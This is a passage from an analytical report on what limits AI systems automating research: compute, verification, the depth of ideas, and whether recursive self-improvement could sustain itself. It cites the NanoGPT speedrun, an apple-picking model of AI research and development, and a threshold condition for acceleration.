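Models did much better on TasteVal, where they had a score to guide them, so some of what looks like poor judgment may come from a lack of feedback. Two papers are too few to show how much of the problem better feedback would solve.

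### Compute and the time experiments take

Other researchers expect computing power to run short before ideas or checks do. Interviewees mentioned it more often than any other constraint, in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, compared with five for data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 per cent. If AI systems produced ten times as many good ideas but the company had the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

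How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu, who estimated this using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, research labour and computing power can substitute for each other, so smarter researchers could manage with fewer chips. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI systems, research requires both, so a shortage of chips would hold it back. The data don't show which version is right.

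A shortage of compute is partly a verification problem. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and often the only way to find out is a large training run, which uses compute for verification. A reliable way to predict the result from small runs would therefore reduce both problems, although developing each method would still take compute.

Execution and verification overlap even more outside computing. In a drug trial, researchers wait months or years to see what happens to patients, and that wait is part of both doing the research and checking the claim. Generating hypotheses faster doesn't shorten it, so by Amdahl's law the wait limits how much the whole process can speed up, whether we count it as execution or verification.

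### When a good score is cheap

Much progress in machine learning is easy to measure, which weakens the case that verification is the hardest obstacle in that field. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can test an idea by training a small model and timing the run. METR (2026) traced the sources of the first 31-fold gain in speed. Ideas imported from other projects made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and newly invented ideas another 1.6 times. These factors multiply, so invention accounts for only about a seventh of the progress on a logarithmic scale. A system that knows the literature and can run quick tests could make many such improvements without answering a difficult scientific question.

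Cheap scoring hasn't been enough for agents to find the deeper improvements, however. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot quickly picks every apple it can reach, including some that people missed, but the high apples stay on the tree. Their equation for the share of apples left is

apples left = *λ* e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

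Here *λ* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which they find apples. The agent appears only in the first term because spending more on it doesn't help find the high apples.

Suppose a training method has 100 possible improvements, of which an agent could find 40, and people have already found half of those 40 and half of the other 60. That leaves 20 improvements the agent could find and 30 it couldn't. The agent might find all 20 in a weekend, but running it for another weekend would add nothing. In this model, it is best to spend money on agents first, then switch to people once the agents' returns fall. METR similarly expects an agent's expenditure horizon to be shorter on problems where other agents have already made improvements.

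The speedrun contains both kinds of improvement. In October 2024, people developed Muon, a new way of updating a model's numbers during training. It cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers of several much larger models later adopted it. The four official records up to early 2026 that credited an AI agent along with a person came from shallower changes. One replaced loops with faster library functions, for a gain of about 1.2 per cent, and another combined two operations on the chip, for about 0.9 per cent.

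These later contributors could test ideas faster than the people who developed Muon, because each run took much less time. The agents' changes were therefore not shallow because results were hard to check. The agents may have lacked a deeper idea, or the persistence to develop one through several failed versions. People in the contest had already found many of the easier improvements, so the agents' small gains don't prove they were incapable of larger ones.

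The cost of checking can still put an improvement out of an agent's reach, as can the depth of the idea it requires. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, where each trial is quick and cheap. They expect less progress in pretraining, where testing whether a change works at scale is expensive.

The model predicts a jump in progress each time a more capable agent appears, followed by diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that, for March 2026, a jump equals between a week and a month of professional work. Newer agents can make more progress, so those estimates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

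### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

If agents improve AI research and the research then produces better agents, progress could shift from a long series of jumps to continuous acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues examine when this would happen, defining self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Automating all the research wouldn't guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding new improvements might grow faster than the AI researchers' abilities.

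In a simplified form, their condition is

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

- *r* is the return on research, or the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that a 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually brings. Efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach the same ability.
- *e* is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- *k* is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

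They set *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set *k* at about 6.5, based on how scores rise with computing power. The condition then holds if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, one extra point would eventually bring only about 0.6 of another, so the acceleration would fade unless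 companies kept adding people or chips.

The 9 per cent estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, which would put the true value below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value has been rising. On TasteVal, the computer time that models save has recently grown by about 16 per cent for each index point, although savings on eight benchmark tasks aren't the same as making all of AI research more productive. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

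The recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't contradict the estimate, because a feedback loop can speed up progress considerably while still depending on more chips and staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and adds that a system could cross it before anyone sees progress speed up.

Verification affects this calculation because it influences what AI systems can improve. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, than where they are hard to check, such as designing a new architecture. Amdahl's law implies that improving only the easily checked processes brings less and less benefit once the others use most of the computing power. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at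 most twice as fast on that chip.

They therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI systems might improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and tuning algorithms, but slowly at work that is harder to check. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if an agent optimizing only for a benchmark score discovered a much better way for models to learn from a few examples.

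### Which obstacle comes first in which field

No single ranking of the obstacles fits all of these cases. The table gives the most plausible main obstacle in each case for a system working alone in late 2026. The evidence is more limited for the last three rows than for the first two.

| Kind of work | Leading obstacle | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Choosing a statement that matters | Software checks the proof, but not its importance |
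| Making training faster on a fixed, cheap test | Finding deeper ideas | The score arrives within minutes, but agents' gains have often been shallow |
| Improving how the largest models learn | Compute and verification together | Only an expensive run can show whether a method works at scale |
| Explaining why a model, a cell or an economy behaves as it does | Verification, along with judgment about what to test | Several explanations can fit the same result |
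| Finding a safe and effective drug | Physical experiments, which also verify the claim | Tests in animals and patients take years |
| Setting the agenda in AI safety or political science | Choosing the question | Experts often disagree about which questions are good |

The ranking also depends on how a claim will be used. A company that adopts a useless change to its training code may waste only a little computer time, so it can tolerate a fairly poor checker if the agent also finds many changes that work. In the example of the 1,000 claims, the harm from a false one would be well below 0.29, so doubling the good ideas would help more than improving the checker. A false claim about a drug's safety could injure patients and mislead other laboratories for years. For such claims, a better checker would be worth more, even if it led to no additional discoveries.
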